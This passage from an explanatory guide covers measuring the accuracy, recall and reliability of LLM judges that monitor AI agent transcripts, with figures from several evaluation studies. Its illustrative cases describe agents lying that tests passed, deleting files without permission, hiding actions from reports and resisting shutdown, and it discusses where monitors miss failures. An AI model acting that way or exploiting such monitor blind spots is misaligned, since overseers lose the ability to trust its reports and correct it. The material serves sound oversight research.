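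With 40 transcripts, the correlations are also imprecise. Rough 95% intervals run from 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and from 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. Choosing transcripts from across the whole range of scores probably raised the correlations as well, because transcripts are easier to rank correctly when some are blatant and others harmless. In a batch where nearly every score is 1, 2 or 3, small disagreements would change the order much more.

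Bloom's headline figure depends on a threshold of 7, and a correlation can't show whether the judge gives a 7 where a person would. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the judge's scores and the human scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found the most consistent agreement in the low and high groups. This is better evidence for Bloom's purpose than the correlation of 0.86, because a judge like judge A would have failed this check. Adding a count of misses and false alarms at the threshold for each behaviour would make the evidence stronger.

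### Apollo's 16 judges

Apollo Research had far more material, a set of coding sessions with inserted failures, but models had produced the reference scores. Of the 16 judges, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest Spearman correlation with those scores, at 0.90. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.89 even without extended reasoning, with a mean absolute error of 0.96 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also without extended reasoning, was at the low end with 0.67.

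Even when the average error is about one point on a ten-point scale, the errors on a single transcript can be much larger. In one session, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference severity was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the session a 1, Opus 4.8 a 3, GPT-5.4 a 5, GPT-5.5 a 7 and the small GPT-5.4 Nano an 8. With a threshold of 7, the last two scores would have sent a harmless session to a reviewer.

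GPT-5.5 scored this session five points too high, yet on average it scored at or below the reference. Moving its threshold would therefore not fix its errors, though it would fix judge A's. Apollo notes that judges can overstate minor failures while understating serious ones. A developer would then have to correct each part of the scale separately, and there may be too few severe examples to correct the top of the scale well.

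Two judges from the same company also tend to make the same mistakes. The scores of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 correlated at 0.93, more closely than any judge's scores did with the reference. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between some Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Agreement from a second Claude judge is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Averaging the scores of judges from different companies worked better. The average of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference and an average error of 0.85 points. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Apollo chose the best combinations using the same transcripts it measured them on.

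### Choosing a threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It therefore shows how many cases the judge would miss at a given threshold, which Spearman's correlation and mean absolute error do not. Suppose the judge in the running example gives scores from 1 to 10, and its usual error rates are those at a threshold of 7.

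| Flag at or above | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Deceptive transcripts caught (of 200) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45% | 0.5% | 90 | 49 | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 3% | 160 | 294 | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 12% | 184 | 1,176 | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 40% | 196 | 3,920 | 5% |

Each row is one point on the curve. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 catches 24 more deceptive transcripts but adds 882 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed deception is relative to the reviewer time spent on false alarms, which can't be determined by measuring the judge.

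The area under the curve, usually written AUC or AUROC, summarises a judge's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Connecting the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.95 for this judge.

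Like J, the area doesn't depend on prevalence, so it's convenient for comparing judges across datasets. But most of it comes from thresholds that nobody would use. About 0.86 of the 0.95 lies beyond a false-positive rate of 12%, where a reviewer would have to open more than 1,000 honest transcripts. Two judges could have the same total area but very different true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate. A partial area avoids this problem by stopping at the highest false-positive rate that a team could tolerate. The area also depends only on the order of the scores, so judge A would have a perfect area of 1.

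### Calibration

Researchers use "calibration" in two senses. Apollo uses it to mean that a judge's severity scores are close to the reference scores. In statistics, the word usually applies to probabilities. A judge is calibrated in this sense if, for example, about 70% of the transcripts to which it assigns a 70% probability of deception are deceptive. To check this, a developer groups the transcripts by stated probability and compares the average probability in each group with the share of its transcripts labeled deceptive. A typical rubric doesn't define severity scores as probabilities, so a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% probability of deception.

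Reviewers can use calibrated probabilities to decide how much to trust each flag, but a change in prevalence can easily make those probabilities wrong. On a balanced validation set, 96% of the running example's flags are right, so a judge that attached "96% likely" to every flag would be calibrated there. At a prevalence of 2%, only 35% of its flags would be right. The probability is simple to correct if the error rates stay the same and the new prevalence is known. Multiplying the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate (0.80/0.03, or about 26.7) by the prevalence odds (2/98) gives odds of 0.54 to 1, or a probability of 35%.

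A judge can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. In the running example, a judge that gave every transcript the same 2% probability of containing a lie would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone find the lies.

### Accuracy on one characteristic and on another

All these figures can change considerably with the characteristic being judged, even if the model and the material stay the same. In Apollo's data, a single judge's Spearman correlation varied by up to about 0.15 across the five kinds of failure, and its mean absolute error by up to about 0.9 points. Nearly every judge did best on unauthorised deletions, and most did worst on failures to follow instructions. This may be because a deletion is a visible command, while deciding whether an agent stayed within its instructions requires working out what the user meant. The best judges varied less, but Gemini 3.5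 Flash did markedly worse on exposed personal data and ignored instructions than on the other three.

Narrow factual questions are probably the easiest for automated judges. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five small open models harmful questions, sometimes with a Wikipedia article containing the answer. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each response conveyed the specific content of a reference answer, and told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and safety warnings. On 100 responses, the judge agreed with two human annotators 96% and 95% of the time, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.90. The kappa between the annotators was 0.94, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

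These kappas come from a roughly balanced sample, which tends to make kappa higher. A judge with error rates of 4% in both directions would have a kappa of 0.92 on such a sample but only 0.47 at a prevalence of 2%. Opus 4.7 must have had a false-alarm rate below 4% in at least some conditions, because it credited one of the models with the right answer only 0.3% of the time when that model received irrelevant documents. The paper's authors also did the annotation themselves, and they knew exactly what the question was meant to capture.

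The same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 a less clear-cut question: whether a model had refused because the request was unsafe, because it lacked the information, or for some other reason. Agreement with the annotators fell to about 85%, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.73, although the kappa between the annotators was still 0.86. In almost all the disagreements, the annotators thought the response wasn't a refusal. The judge couldn't give that answer, because an earlier step had already classed the response as a refusal and its three labels covered only the reasons for refusing. Part of the drop in agreement is therefore due to the labels available to the judge, and part may be due to the change of model.

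Agreement fell further on the broad question of whether a response was unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three models built to judge this: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, but ShieldGemma agreed with them at only 0.47 and 0.48. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which model was right. Each model flagged between 14% and 20% of responses overall, but they often flagged different ones. On questions about fraud and scams, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of responses, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and none is specifically about fraud. A developer who had tested ShieldGemma only on questions about explosives, where it flagged more responses than the other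 two, would not have learned that it flagged almost none on fraud.

### The bias that judges did not report

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical advice in Rwanda, found an even sharper contrast between characteristics. The study collected about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers, most written by language models and some by clinicians. Six Rwandan clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and potential for demographic bias. Five LLM judges scored the same answers using the same rubric and four worked examples.

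The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' score. Claude Opus 4.1 did best but met this standard on only four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Claude's average score across all criteria was close to the clinicians', partly because it was slightly too lenient on some criteria and slightly too harsh on others, so these errors offset each other.

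Virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, but the clinicians did not. Combining the five judges into weighted "juries" didn't solve the problem, because an average can't recover a distinction that the individual judges never made. The judges must have been somewhat sensitive to the setting, though, because they did better on a related criterion, whether an answer took account of local conditions in Rwanda.

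The result resembles that of a judge that never flags anything. If the clinicians considered most answers free of bias, a judge that gave only perfect scores would agree with them most of the time, but its kappa and J would be 0 and its area under the ROC curve 0.5. The judges also agreed with one another more closely than with the clinicians, with an average weighted kappa of 0.53 against 0.22, so agreement among several judges would have given false reassurance.

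Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their reference scores could be wrong, even though pairs of clinicians discussed their scores until they were at most one point apart. On some criteria, a judge that disagreed with this consensus might have been closer to the truth. This defence is less convincing for demographic bias, because a judge that gives every answer the same score provides no information about which answers are biased, whether or not the clinicians were right. The models also date from 2025, and the researchers used one simple prompt without trying to improve it. Newer models, or a rubric with examples of bias in Rwandan medicine, might give better results.

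The design of the criteria may matter as much as the model. OpenAI's HealthBench, another medical benchmark, gives its judge narrow yes/no criteria written for each conversation, such as whether the answer states the right dose. According to Williams and colleagues, its developers reported that the older GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they examined. A developer could try the same approach for demographic bias by listing the specific forms it might take in each case, but someone would first have to know those forms.

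## Measuring completeness, or how much the judge misses

Because clinicians had scored the same answers, Williams and colleagues could tell that their judges never reported demographic bias. Developers rarely have a similar record of the problems a judge should find. They see the transcripts the judge flagged, but to find the ones it missed, someone has to search the thousands it didn't flag.

### Transcripts, instances and kinds of failure

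Recall for whole transcripts is the true-positive rate. It doesn't show whether the judge found every instance within a transcript, or whether the rubric has a criterion for every kind of failure. Those questions need their own measures:

instance recall = instances reported / all instances

criterion coverage = kinds of failure the rubric covers / all kinds that occur

Suppose that 100 of the 200 deceptive transcripts in the running example contain one lie each and the other 100 contain five each, which makes 600 lies. The judge stops at the first lie it finds in each transcript, so it reports 160. Suppose also that the agents committed 400 failures of three kinds that the rubric doesn't mention, such as leaking passwords.

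| What is counted | Reported | Existing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| Lies | 160 | 600 | 27% |
| Failures of all four kinds | 160 | 1,000 | 16% |

The last row, criterion coverage, is completeness in the strictest sense. It is 25% because the rubric covers only one of the four kinds of failure. Each shortfall needs a different fix. Lowering the threshold may catch more transcripts, and asking the judge to list every instance may catch more lies, but only a new criterion will make the judge report leaked passwords.

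A recall figure that pools several criteria can hide that the judge misses every failure on one of them. If 90 of 100 failures are easy to spot, and the judge catches all of those but none of the other ten, its recall is 90%. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) describes a language model that checked written software requirements for several kinds of defect. The model almost never identified incorrect or unnecessary requirements, and its results on ambiguous wording were middling. Recall therefore needs a separate figure for each criterion.

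### What a written critique leaves out

Some judges write a critique of several sentences, and a yes/no label can't show how much of the problem the critique covers. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to measure this by splitting a critique into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that convey a piece of information on their own. Precision is the share of the critique's units that are factual. Recall is the share of units in a reference critique that the judge's critique states or implies. The reference critique is meant to be accurate and thorough.

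Suppose a reference critique of a coding session contains five units:

1. The agent said that the tests had passed but never ran them.
2. It deleted a configuration file without permission.
3. It left the deletion out of its report.
4. It claimed to have made a backup that doesn't exist.
5. It blamed a network error that never happened.

The judge's critique makes four points. It correctly reports the untested code and the deleted file, and also that the agent copied a customer's email address into a log, which the reference critique omits. Its fourth point, that the agent exposed a password, is false. Precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and recall is 2 out of 5, or 40%, which gives an F1 score of 0.52. The email address counts towards precision but not recall, so finding a problem that the reference leaves out doesn't raise the judge's score for completeness.

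The measurement therefore depends heavily on the reference critique, which GPT-4 writes in this method. GPT-4 also splits the critiques into units and decides whether each unit is factual or covered. Human raters gave its reference critiques an average of 6.56 out of 7, and its decisions on single units matched human labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's did. But a well-written critique can still omit a failure, and raters might not notice unless they had searched the answer for failures themselves.

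Counting units also favours long critiques. In Sun and colleagues' test data, human-written critiques averaged 3.3 units and the reference critiques 7.0, so a person who named the only important error could still get low recall. For safety work, it would make more sense to count distinct failures and give the serious ones more weight.

Having people write the references would not fully solve the problem. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to list everything an answer should contain. They take a fixed set of source texts and measure the share of the relevant facts in them that an answer covers. A developer could use the combined findings of several reviewers in the same way, as long as they describe the result as recall relative to those findings.

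### Reading the unflagged transcripts

The most direct way to find misses is to read transcripts that the judge did not flag. Suppose a developer reads 300 of the 9,546 unflagged transcripts in the running example, chosen at random, and finds no deception. If a share q of the unflagged transcripts were deceptive, the probability of this result would be about (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when q is about 1%. More generally, if n randomly chosen transcripts contain no deception, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

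One per cent of 9,546 transcripts is about 95. The judge found 160 deceptive ones, so its recall could be as low as 160 / (160 + 95), or 63%. In the example, the judge actually missed 40, and a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 28% of the time. To show that recall was at least 90%, the developer would have to read about 1,600 unflagged transcripts without finding any deception.

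Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to search a large collection of documents for evidence. They measure it with elusion, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as misses / (misses + correct negatives). Elusion in the running example is 40 / 9,546, or 0.4%. Like raw accuracy, elusion looks good whenever failures are rare, so it means little until converted into a number of misses.

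Reviewers can find misses faster by starting with borderline scores. With the running example's earlier thresholds, 906 of the unflagged transcripts scored 5 or 6, including 24 of the 40 misses. A reviewer who read 150 of these would find about four deceptive ones, compared with fewer than one, on average, in 150 drawn from all the unflagged transcripts. But the other 16 misses are spread over 8,640 transcripts with lower scores. If the reviewer read 150 of those and found no deceptive ones, the upper limit on the miss rate in that group would still be 2%, or about 173 misses. Borderline transcripts help reviewers learn what the judge gets wrong, but setting a firm limit on total misses also requires a large sample of lower-scoring transcripts.

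Any such sample has to be weighted by the size of the group it came from. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three judges this way, using four flagged, three unflagged and three borderline cases for each. Ten cases can reveal a badly broken judge but, as the study acknowledges, they are too few to set a tight limit on its errors.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, used a keyword search rather than a language model to find messages in which an agent had asked for confirmation. The first round of human review covered only the messages the search had marked, so it could not show what the search had missed. Later rounds covered more messages and brought the total to 28, of which the search had marked seven. The true total may be higher, because some of the remaining messages went unread.

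### Planting failures

A developer can estimate how many failures a judge misses by planting a known number of them. Suppose a judge finds 160 natural cases of deception in a set of transcripts, and also flags 40 of the 50 transcripts with planted deception that the developer added. Its estimated recall is 80%, which suggests that there are 160 / 0.8 = 200 natural cases and that it missed 40. This estimate is reliable only if natural deception is as easy to find as the planted kind. If the judge catches 40% of natural cases, there are actually 400, and it missed 240.

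The result also depends on the kind of failure the developer plants. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, contains 60 planted one-digit slips and 60 planted conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula. Each judge saw the altered step and the original separately, and got credit only if it flagged the altered step and not the original. Each of the four judges flagged at most about a third of the conceptual errors.

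A test that plants errors can penalise a judge for finding real ones, because the unaltered material may also contain errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers checked 25 answers that judges had flagged even though the answers did not repeat a planted false claim. The automatic labels counted all 25 as false alarms, but the reviewers found other real errors in 22 of them and no clear false alarm among the other three.

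Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided that problem by writing a script that correctly handles customer-support requests in a simulated support desk. He then planted one of six kinds of fault in the script's runs, which gave him 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Qwen 2.5 14B judged the runs in two ways. As an outcome-only judge, it saw the customer's request and the script's final reply. It also worked as a step-by-step judge, which saw every action and was told to check each one.

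Four of the faults left the final reply unchanged, so the outcome-only judge could not detect them. One such fault might be refunding an order without checking whether the customer was eligible. The judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs that contained these faults, depending on the fault, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean versions from the flag rate on the faulty ones, and calls the difference "paired discrimination".

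| Fault | Outcome-only: recall | Outcome-only: paired difference | Step-by-step: recall | Step-by-step: paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that leave the reply unchanged | 34% to 76% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Agent stops too early | 100% | 66 points | 96% | 96 points |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 16 points | 18% | 18 points |

The outcome-only judge has much higher recall on invented promises than the step-by-step judge, but their paired differences are nearly equal. This is because the outcome-only judge also raised false alarms on 33 of the 100 clean runs, while the step-by-step judge raised none. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, but it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

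Seeing every step did not make the judge check the reply against the evidence. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that was not in the records. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with 0.92 confidence, that the agent had followed the procedure. The test used only four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them in all eight runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs combined, so the 18% overall catch rate mostly reflects how often that one sentence appeared.

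The two judges also had different instructions. Mohammadi later gave the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, and the paired difference on the four hidden kinds of fault fell from 100 to 69 points. The difference therefore depends on both what the judge sees and what it is asked to look for.

These are small, old models working in one simulated support desk, and a current model would probably catch more of the false promises. But no model can detect a fault that is absent from its input, so that part of the result should hold for any judge. Mohammadi also had Qwen run the support desk in 60 episodes. An automatic check found that it stopped too early in 13 of them. The step-by-step judge flagged six of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. Thirteen cases are few, but they suggest that 88% recall on planted faults may be a poor guide to recall on natural ones.

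### Estimating the total from two judges

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two judges. Suppose judge A finds 60 deceptive transcripts and judge B finds 50, with 30 in common. B found half of A's 60. If B also found half of everything else, its 50 are half of the total:

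estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two judges together found 80 of an estimated 100 transcripts, so about 20 remain unfound. Judge A's recall is about 60%, judge B's is about 50%, and their combined recall is about 80%. People have to confirm the findings before estimating the total, because false alarms that only one judge raises would inflate it.

Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from two registers. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman that reduces bias in small samples, where a and b are the two counts and m is the number in common:

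N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 99 for the two judges, with a 95% interval from about 84 to 115. Their combined recall could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 95%, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

The most doubtful assumption is that the judges miss things independently. Suppose there are really 200 deceptive transcripts, but 100 contain a kind of deception that neither judge can recognise. The judges' findings would be the same, and the estimate would still be 100. Their combined recall would appear to be 80% when it was really 40%. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of case reporting in Belgium, warns of the same bias. The microbiologists behind one of its two lists also had a legal duty to report cases to the other, so a case on one list was more likely to be on both. This makes the estimated total too low and the estimated completeness of the lists too high.

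Language models share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. He estimates that a panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore worth about 2.2. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones overall and 2.9 on a safety dataset. Neither study measured missed failures in transcripts, but judges' errors are unlikely to be independent there.

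The two judges in an overlap estimate should therefore be as different as possible, and at least come from different companies. A model might be better paired with a person or a keyword search than with a second model. Testing whether two sources are independent requires at least a third source (*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*).

With several judges, a developer can use Chao's estimator, which puts the number of unfound cases at about f₁² / 2f₂, where f₁ is the number of cases that only one judge found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If these were 24 and 18, about 16 cases would remain unfound. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses the method to decide when people searching a document collection can stop reading, and reports good results in simulations. But the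 estimator can't count failures that no judge is able to detect. When judges miss the same kinds of failures, any such estimate is better treated as a minimum for the total number of failures and a maximum for completeness.

### Problems that the judge wrote down and nobody acted on

A failure can also be lost after the judge has found it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each conversation on customer intent, personalisation and brand voice, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate then passed or failed the conversation.

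In one batch of conversations, human reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a second batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none (95% interval from 0% to 14%). The numbering of the conversations suggests that the second batch includes the first. If so, the two catches can't have come from the gate, because it didn't fail any of the 100 conversations. They may have come from the judge's log of low scores.

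In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge had filed all but one of them under "brand voice", because its rubric had no category that fit better. In one scenario, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge logged this under brand voice too. Reviewers found 30 recurring problems across all batches, and the rubric had no criterion for 15 of them, which involved tasks such as keeping track of the cart or handling an allergy.

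The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. Neither a better rubric nor a perfect judge would have changed its verdicts, and it would still have caught none of the 23 defects. The study's data show that the low recall measures the gate's performance, although the title and abstract attribute it to the judge.

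Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defect. Its notes are weaker evidence for this than they appear, since nobody seems to have checked whether each one was right. Two annotators separately read 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. From this, the overlap method estimates that about 17 of the 80 conversations, or 21%, had defects. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its 220 conversations. If defects were equally common there, more than half of the notes were false alarms. The judge's own recall remains unknown.

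These results come from one company and small counts. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and a program generated the conversations, with extra weight on the complicated orders that the gate handled worst. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere, but the wiring problem could easily occur in other systems, and it is easy to check for by following a known failure from the judge's note to the point where somebody acts on it. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks pass later filters and reach human reviewers. If a judge flags 80% of failures and a later filter keeps three-quarters of those, reviewers see 60% of the failures.

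### One rule at a time or all at once

Adding criteria to a rubric should improve its coverage, but it can also change how a judge applies the existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a Princeton University study, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Six judges read 500 scenarios, most of them exchanges between a user and an AI system. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and then the whole set in a single call.

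A response that breaks any one rule also breaks the set. The researchers therefore counted a judge as inconsistent on a scenario if its verdict on the whole set differed from its most severe verdict on any single rule. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules. With all 57, they were inconsistent on 40% to 80%, and were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole set.

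In one scenario, a parent asked whether a 10-year-old could take melatonin. The AI system replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it checked all 57 rules. In another scenario, the system told a slightly drunk user to take the wheel from a drunker driver. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B classified this reply as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked the single rule, but as safe advice when it checked the full set.

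The difference arose because the judges applied individual rules differently, not because they failed to combine their verdicts correctly. When they had to give a verdict on each rule within the single call, their overall verdict almost always matched those verdicts. Each judge showed a statistically significant change on between 65% and 79% of the rules. All six judges became less likely to find a violation of one rule that forbids a model to pursue goals other than those it was given.

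The study has no correct labels, so it can't establish whether the long rubric made the judges miss violations. A "miss" only means that a judge contradicted its own single-rule verdict, and the single-rule verdict could be the mistaken one. If each check had a false-positive rate of just 2% and the errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm on 68% of harmless responses, which may explain some of the growth in inconsistency. Many of the largest changes also involved rules about style, such as "Be warm", where a judge checking only that rule may be too strict. A rule can also legitimately mean something different in context, as it does in law. The melatonin and drink-driving cases look like real misses, but the researchers chose them as illustrations. People would have to label a random sample of the disagreements to find out how many are real misses.

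Telling judges to go through the rules one by one did not reliably help. Requiring a written verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better for Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model, and reduced its inconsistency on new scenarios from 71% to 38%. But the training rewarded agreement with the model's own single-rule verdicts, so if those were too strict, it made the full verdicts too strict as well. Liao and colleagues also had a program rewrite the rules to make them less ambiguous. The two best versions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. They removed the inconsistency in 18% and 21% of scenarios and introduced it in 4%.

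Checking every rule separately would take 570,000 calls for the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, and false alarms would accumulate. A developer could instead use separate calls only for the few rules where a miss would be most serious, and check the others together. Reviewers could then read the transcripts on which the two methods give different results.

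## Measuring reliability across repeats, wordings and judges

Liao and colleagues found that a judge can report a violation when it checks one rule alone, but not when the same rule is part of a longer list. The response being judged is the same in both cases, so the judge is unreliable whichever verdict is right. To measure reliability, a developer keeps the content fixed, changes something that shouldn't matter and sees how often the verdict changes. The developer can run the same judge again, reword or reorder the material, or use a different judge. These tests are cheap because they don't need reference labels, but without labels they can't show whether a verdict is correct.

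### The same judge, run again

A language model's output is partly random, so a judge can give different verdicts on identical input. For yes/no verdicts, the simplest measure of this is the flip rate, the share of transcripts on which two runs disagree. If runs of the judge in the running example are independent, two runs disagree on 32% of deceptive transcripts (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 5.8% of honest ones. The overall flip rate is only 6.3% because nearly all the transcripts are honest.

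This makes the judge look much steadier than it is. The two runs together would flag about 770 transcripts, but about 630 of these, or 82%, would be flagged in only one run. A developer can calculate this second percentage without any labels, and it is more useful when the characteristic is rare.

The usual measure of reliability for severity scores is the standard deviation across repeats. Suppose a judge scores three transcripts five times each, and reviewers read any transcript that scores 7 or more.

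| Transcript | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| B | 6, 7, 6, 7, 7 | 6.6 | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 8, 10, 9, 10, 8 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 |

Transcript C has the largest standard deviation, but its verdict never changes. The verdict on B changes between runs, although its scores vary less. The effect of a given amount of variation on the verdicts therefore depends on how many transcripts score close to the threshold.

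The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares this variation with the differences between transcripts. With B for the variance between transcripts and W for the variance across repeats of the same transcript, it is

ICC = B / (B + W)

In the table, B is about 12.6 and W about 0.43, so the ICC is 0.97. If the transcripts had been more alike, with a B of 0.5, the same variation across repeats would have given an ICC of 0.54. A judge can therefore get a high ICC on a test set that mixes blatant and harmless cases, and a much lower ICC on a batch of ordinary transcripts.

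Developers can make a judge give the same answer each time by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) calls the result "fixed randomness" and points out that even deterministic settings give only one sample of a judge's behaviour. A judge that assigns a 55% probability to "deceptive" and 45% to "honest" would answer "deceptive" every time at the lowest temperature. Its flip rate would be zero, even though a trivial change to the prompt might reverse the verdict.

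To test repeatability for Bloom, Gupta and colleagues had Claude models and GPT-5 score each of 50 transcripts five times, in each of three evaluation suites. The Claude judges almost never changed their scores, and Claude Sonnet 4 was especially consistent. GPT-5's scores varied considerably, particularly for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and varied more without extended reasoning. They also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores, some of which are likely to be near Bloom's threshold of 7, where a one-point change can change the verdict. The researchers put something unique in every prompt to prevent the provider from reusing stored computation, so the judges' inputs also differed slightly between repeats.

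It matters that the judges reread the same transcripts. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times from the start. The scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages, where small differences in the conversation could change how the tested model behaved. That variation comes from the tested model and the simulated user as well as the judge, so it can't be used to measure the judge's reliability.

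### Steady and wrong

Among the 16 judges that Apollo Research compared, those that varied less across repeats tended to perform better, and larger and newer models varied less. But this pattern holds across models of very different ability, and a particular judge can still be consistent and wrong, as Qwen 3 8B was.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

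| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average leniency | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Its scores typically varied by less than a third of a point between runs and were 23 points too high on average, so more runs would not have corrected the error. The two judges agreed more closely with each other (0.53) than either did with people.

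Both judges are small models from 2024, and they rated the general quality of answers written by a tiny version of the even older GPT-2. A current judge would probably match people much better, and we can learn little from these numbers about how well any model detects deception.

The ICC for Tiwari's human raters is also easy to misread. It was 0.996, but it describes the average of all nine raters. Pairs of individual raters had an average correlation of 0.967. The Spearman-Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), converts the reliability r of one rater into the reliability of an average of k raters, and for nine raters it turns 0.967 into 0.996. An ICC for an average therefore can't be compared directly with an ICC for a single rater. Even 0.967 is unusually high for people rating open-ended answers, so these raters may have shared a simple way of scoring.

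### The same content in a different form

A judge should also give the same verdict when somebody rewords the rubric, translates the transcript or changes the order of two answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND for stress-testing judges, and lists sensitivity to the prompt among the known problems.

The result of such a test depends heavily on what the tester changes. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a repeat-run reliability of at least 0.95 but a position bias above 0.10. Soumik, in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judge models and measured a position bias of no more than 0.04. But the same judges had a style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76, which a developer who only swapped the order of the answers would have missed. This bias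 arose mostly because the judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models also preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

With several versions of each item, or several judges, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two sets of verdicts and missing ones:

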